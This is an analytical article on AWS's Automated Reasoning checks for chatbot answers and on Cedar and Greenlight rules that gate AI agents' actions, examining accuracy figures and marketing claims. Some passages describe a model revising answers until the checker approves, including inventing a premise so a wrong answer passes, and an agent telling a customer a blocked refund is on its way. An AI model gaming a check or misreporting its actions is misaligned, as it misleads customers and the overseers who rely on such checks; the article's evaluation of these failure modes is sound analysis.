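It is fairer to describe ARc's contribution by how much an approval raises the odds that an answer is correct. In the experiment, those odds were about 2 to 1 before the check and about 17 to 1 after an approval, an improvement by a factor of eight. For the panel of judges, the factor was six. These factors don't depend on how often the chatbot is wrong, so they are easier to apply to another setting, but only if the chatbot makes similar kinds of mistakes there.

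In the November version of the paper, the researchers added to the confusion by describing the soundness score as "the probability that content classified as valid is actually valid". Those words define precision, which was 92.6%, but the formula beside them gave 99.2%. The description in the later version matches the formula. A reader who knows only the advertised figure could easily make the same mistake and assume that 99 out of 100 approved answers are right.

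*Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, by Raza and Milic-Frayling, evaluates a related method with a different pair of measures, precision and coverage. Coverage is the share of cases in which the method can verify its answer. On ConditionalQA-logic, ARc's approvals had a precision of 94.4% and covered 10.6% of the decisions. A customer would learn more from those two numbers than from "up to 99%".

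### What happens to the refused answers

An and colleagues also argue that a refusal isn't a failure. Wrongly approving an answer, such as one that tells a customer they qualify for a loan at 0% interest, can do real harm. If ARc withholds approval, a language model can revise the answer using ARc's feedback, or the company can pass the question to its staff. The researchers accept low recall in regulated industries to avoid wrong approvals.

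Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the volume. AWS executives have recently made a similar point about small error rates while promoting AWS Greenlight, a separate service for controlling AI agents. Faye (2026), in *AWS executives*, reports that Shawn Bice, who runs AI services at AWS, gave the example of an airline that handles 100,000 rebookings a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 travellers. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success.

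Suppose a company's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day and 5% of them are wrong. At the rates from the experiment, ARc would wrongly approve about 90 of the 5,000 wrong answers, which is a large improvement over letting them all through. But it would also withhold approval from about 81,000 correct answers, and the company would need some way to handle those. If it sent them all to staff, very little of the work would be automated.

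People may also get used to mistaken refusals. In the experiment, 64% of the answers that ARc refused were correct. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, raises this concern about checking AI-written code, with ARc as one of two examples. Developers still have to handle many cases that the automatic check can't settle, and Livshits thinks those who tend to accept every suggested change won't handle them carefully. A customer-service agent with a long queue might behave similarly.

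### How far the results carry over

The faulty answers are artificial, and An and colleagues acknowledge that they may not capture the mistakes language models make in practice. A chatbot might instead invent a deadline or apply a rule from the wrong section of a document. ARc could be better or worse at catching such errors than the artificial ones.

The documents were also fairly easy. In the November version, the researchers attributed the quality of the unvetted policy models to the ConditionalQA policies being small and self-contained. In their test on an airline's refund policy, the soundness score was only 96.8% before vetting.

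The headline result also depends on a small number of errors, only ten wrong approvals. The 1,689 decisions aren't independent, because each pair appears three times, so those ten could come from as few as four different answers. A few harder questions could therefore have pushed the score below 99%.

The AI judges used models from 2025, which are now well behind the frontier, and the choice of model appears to matter. In the November version, a single judge using Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning approved 15.4% of the wrong answers. In the later version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this fell to 8.8%, while recall stayed about the same (57.1% and then 55.0%). The datasets differ slightly, but that is a big improvement from changing the model. Current models would probably do better still, and might already match ARc's soundness score with much higher recall. ARc should also benefit from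 better models, because it uses them for translation.

Newer models still have this problem. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten frontier models and five specialized ones on applying written safety policies to conversations and found them "far from reliable", especially when rules depended on each other or a policy introduced new concepts. Checking a refund answer is a different task, but the difficulties are similar.

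Nobody outside AWS appears to have published a replication. Livshits repeats the company's results without testing them. An exact replication isn't currently possible because the altered version of ConditionalQA is not public. But since the service is publicly available, an outside group could collect real chatbot mistakes about a real policy and count how many ARc approves.

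## Reducing hallucinations compared with eliminating them

A company can make four quite different claims about a product that deals with hallucinations:

- The language model produces fewer false statements.
- A check catches some of the false statements the model produces.
- No false statement gets past the check if it concerns something the policy covers.
- No false statement of any kind gets past the check.

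AWS's wording for Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) has hinted at all four at one time or another.

### "Detect", "minimize", "prevent" and "eliminate"

In a December 2024 press release, AWS offered to help customers "prevent factual errors due to hallucinations", but in its product notice that month it promised only to "help detect hallucinations". A tutorial from the preview period, *Minimize generative AI hallucinations with Amazon Bedrock Automated Reasoning checks*, has "minimize" in its title and "help prevent" in its text. At the general release in August 2025, AWS advertised "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations", and in June 2026 it wrote of "helping detect" them. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an AWS post for startups, uses "eliminate" only in a note about one author, who gives talks on how proof techniques "can eliminate AI hallucinations".

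"Detect" is the most accurate of these words. ARc doesn't change the language model, so the model hallucinates as often as before. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning*, Cook, who works at AWS, describes this as filtering out hallucination "post-inference", meaning after the model has written its answer. "Minimize" and "prevent" can fairly describe what customers read, but only if the company's software acts on the findings.

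ARc approved a few wrong answers in AWS's main experiment, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that nothing false gets through on matters the policy covers. A conditional version of the claim does hold. According to the tutorial, automated reasoning offers "absolute certainty under given assumptions", and ARc's assumptions include a correct policy model, a correct translation and true premises.

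AWS's documentation rules out the claim that ARc eliminates all hallucinations. AWS warns that ARc can't detect off-topic answers, supports only US English, and might not evaluate text that is partly encoded. *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* suggests using other safeguards for text that the policy has no vocabulary for, or serving the answer without this check. The sample code on the same page treats NoTranslations as better than Valid when it combines several findings. If a chatbot explains parental leave correctly and then invents a dental benefit, the code could therefore rate the whole answer as Valid. AWS does tell developers to look at the untranslated parts separately.

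The press has been less careful. When the service became generally available, VentureBeat reported that AWS claimed it could catch "nearly 100% of all hallucinations". In the closest published result, ARc withheld approval from 98% of the wrong answers, but it also withheld approval from 85% of the correct ones, so withholding approval is not the same as catching a hallucination. Every question in that experiment was also about a policy document. AWS's own staff have overstated the results too. Buliani and colleagues write that over 99% of ARc's Valid verdicts were correct, but the figure in the research paper Buliani co-wrote is 93% or 94%, depending on the version.

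Outside experts had doubts from the start. In ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*, Peter van der Putten, who heads the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems and teaches at Leiden University, called the check interesting but no "silver bullet against all forms of hallucinations". He saw it as an extra safeguard for narrow domains with known rules. He wondered why a company wouldn't just give those rules to the chatbot, for instance through retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. A company can give the chatbot the rules and also check its answers, as AWS recommended when it announced the preview. A model that has the rules can still misapply them, as the two Claude models did with the park policy.

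Leonid Feinberg, chief executive of Verax AI, was harsher, telling ITPro that many products already took this approach with limited impact, and that the unpredictability of language models was too complex a problem for "such simple tools". AWS has since published results that partly rebut his criticism, showing that ARc rarely approves a wrong answer about a written policy. The results don't address van der Putten's concern about everything else a chatbot might say.

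### What happens to a refused answer

If an answer is Invalid, AWS recommends sending it back to the language model with the rules it contradicts, asking for a rewrite, and checking the result. The documentation suggests a limit of two to five rounds. After that, the company's software can block the answer and show a standard message, or return the best attempt with a warning. With the warning option, an answer that never passed still reaches the customer. The company can also ask the customer for clarification or pass the question to its staff.

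The solver's feedback is most useful for Satisfiable answers, because it shows which condition is missing. If a chatbot tells a full-time employee, "You are eligible for parental leave," a good rewrite would be, "You are eligible if you have worked here for more than 12 months."

An and colleagues tested this kind of revision on vetted policies from six businesses. ARc approved 9% of the answers at first and 46% after three rounds. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers. Within five rounds, ARc approved 83% of the answers that started as Invalid and 69% of those that started as Satisfiable, but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations and none of those that started as Impossible. This improves how often ARc gives a usable result, but ARc itself judged the revised answers, and the paper reports no human grading of them.

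### Revising an answer until it passes

A check can be less reliable on answers that a model has rewritten to satisfy it than on ordinary answers. The process stops at the first approval, so it selects for the check's mistakes. Suppose a chatbot doesn't know the right answer and submits up to six wrong ones, the original and five rewrites. If each has an independent 1.8% chance of approval, the rate in the main experiment, the check will approve one of them about 10% of the time.

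Feedback often leads the model to a correct answer, which would lower the true rate. But it also shows the model what would pass. In the parental-leave example, the model might write, "Since you have been here over a year, you are eligible," even though the employee never mentioned their length of service. If ARc translates that invented detail as a premise, the verdict will be Valid.

An and colleagues ran a second revision experiment on their research dataset, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote the answers for up to ten rounds. They ran it separately for ARc and each rival checker, using that checker's own feedback. The share of answers ARc approved rose from 10.5% to 23.6%. The share a single AI judge approved rose from 42% to 94.6% after one round and 99.8% after ten.

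The best evidence on whether these approvals were justified comes from 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the documents. ARc eventually approved an answer to one of them, the panel of three AI judges approved answers to nine, and each of the other three methods approved answers to all 14. ARc was clearly much less likely than the other methods to eventually approve an answer to these questions, but with so few of them, its underlying error rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about a third.

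For the rest of the dataset, the researchers had other AI judges assess the final answers. The panel's assessments gave ARc a soundness score of 89.9%, and those of a judge that checks each part of an answer against the document gave it 93.9%, both well short of the 99% target. Because ARc approved so few answers, these scores imply that the panel rejected about 43% of its approvals and the part-by-part judge rejected about 26%.

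But these judges also make mistakes. In the main experiment, the panel rejected 68% of the correct answers and the part-by-part judge rejected 29%, so they could have disagreed with ARc this often even if all of its approvals were right. The disagreement could also reflect real mistakes, and other mistakes may have gone unnoticed because language models wrote, translated and judged the answers. To settle the matter, people who know the policies would have to grade the revised answers.

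### Small error rates over many steps

A small error rate matters more for an AI agent, which carries out a task in a series of steps, such as looking up a booking, changing it and issuing a refund. If each step fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, close to the 35% that Matt Garman gave in December 2026. A 99% chance of success over 1,000 steps would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000.

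The formula assumes that any error ruins the task. Some agents notice their mistakes and undo them, so the real figure may be better, but nobody can undo every payment or database deletion. A chatbot's conversations, by contrast, are mostly unrelated. At the rate in AWS's experiment, 1,000 requests would lead to about six wrong approvals, which would be bad for those customers but wouldn't affect the others.

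### Rules for actions

For agents, AWS also checks the actions themselves, the approach Neha Rungta stressed in December 2025. She described the permission language Cedar to MENA TECH as a "deterministic, machine-checkable way to define authorization", not as a cure for false statements. Because these tools are optional, she wanted people and companies to connect only to systems that follow this model, much as they now avoid websites without valid certificates.

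AWS released Cedar, a language for writing access-control rules, as open-source software in 2023. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), the company proves properties of a formal model of the program that applies the rules, then tests whether the real code matches the model. In *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025), AWS announced a product that enforces rules on agents from outside their code. The product became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and blocks every request that no rule permits.

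Checking an action avoids many of the problems of checking a sentence. When an agent tries to issue a refund, its request is already a structured record, with an action, `ProcessRefund`, and a field such as `refundAmount = 400`. The gateway compares 400 with the limit in the rule. No language model has to translate the request, and the same request gets the same decision every time. If the agent hallucinates a refund of $4,000, the gateway blocks the payment, though it doesn't prevent the hallucination. For actions that go through the gateway, this gives a company something close to a guarantee that no refund will exceed the limit.

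The rules themselves may still fail to express what the company intended. Language models can translate them from English, but this happens before the agent starts work, so people have time to review the result. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes an analysis tool that catches some mistakes. In one example, a rule permits refunds only for customers who are both Gold and Platinum members, because someone wrote "and" instead of "or". No customer can be both, so the tool can prove that the rule never permits anything. But if someone enters a limit of $5,000 instead of $500, the rule is still consistent, so the tool would not flag it.

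Cedar also considers only one request at a time, so a limit of $500 per refund won't stop an agent from issuing ten refunds of $400. In August 2026, InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* described an extension that can take earlier actions into account. It allows rules about running totals, but these are easy to get wrong. For example, a company might cap transfers at a total of $5,000, and an agent might request three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, all three go through because the total is still zero, but if it adds up requests, the gateway blocks the last one. Cedar's formal analysis also doesn't work on rules about earlier actions.

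AWS Greenlight, launched in preview on 1 December 2026, addresses some of these problems. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that a language model drafts the rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past agent activity. Automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict. Before people accept a change, they can see which recorded actions it would have blocked. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Greenlight also looks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email could leak the records, even if each permission seems harmless by itself.

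The claims for Greenlight are stronger than those for ARc. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) refers to "unbreakable rules", and Mzekandaba quotes Garman as saying that the logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. The claim about breaking rules is reasonable for actions that the gateway checks, but misinterpretation is still possible because a language model drafts the rules from ordinary documents and can misread them. Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research, makes this point in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), saying that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. In the same article, Shashi Bellamkonda of Infotech says that a finance department can set a refund limit, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person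 to interpret it.

The information in a request can also be false. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits a bulk discount for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a secure login token, which the language model can't alter, but the model fills in the quantity. If it writes 50 when the customer asked for 5, the request satisfies the rule. Dickson notes that Greenlight's analysis also assumes that tools report correctly, so if an identity check mistakenly returns "verified", the proof won't reveal the mistake.

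Finally, rules about actions don't govern what the agent says. If the gateway blocks a refund, the agent can still tell the customer that the money is on its way. Buliani and colleagues recommend Cedar rules for what an AI does and ARc for what it says, and expect most startups to need both. To check the agent's message about the refund, ARc would again have to translate it into logic, and would need data from another source showing whether the refund went through.
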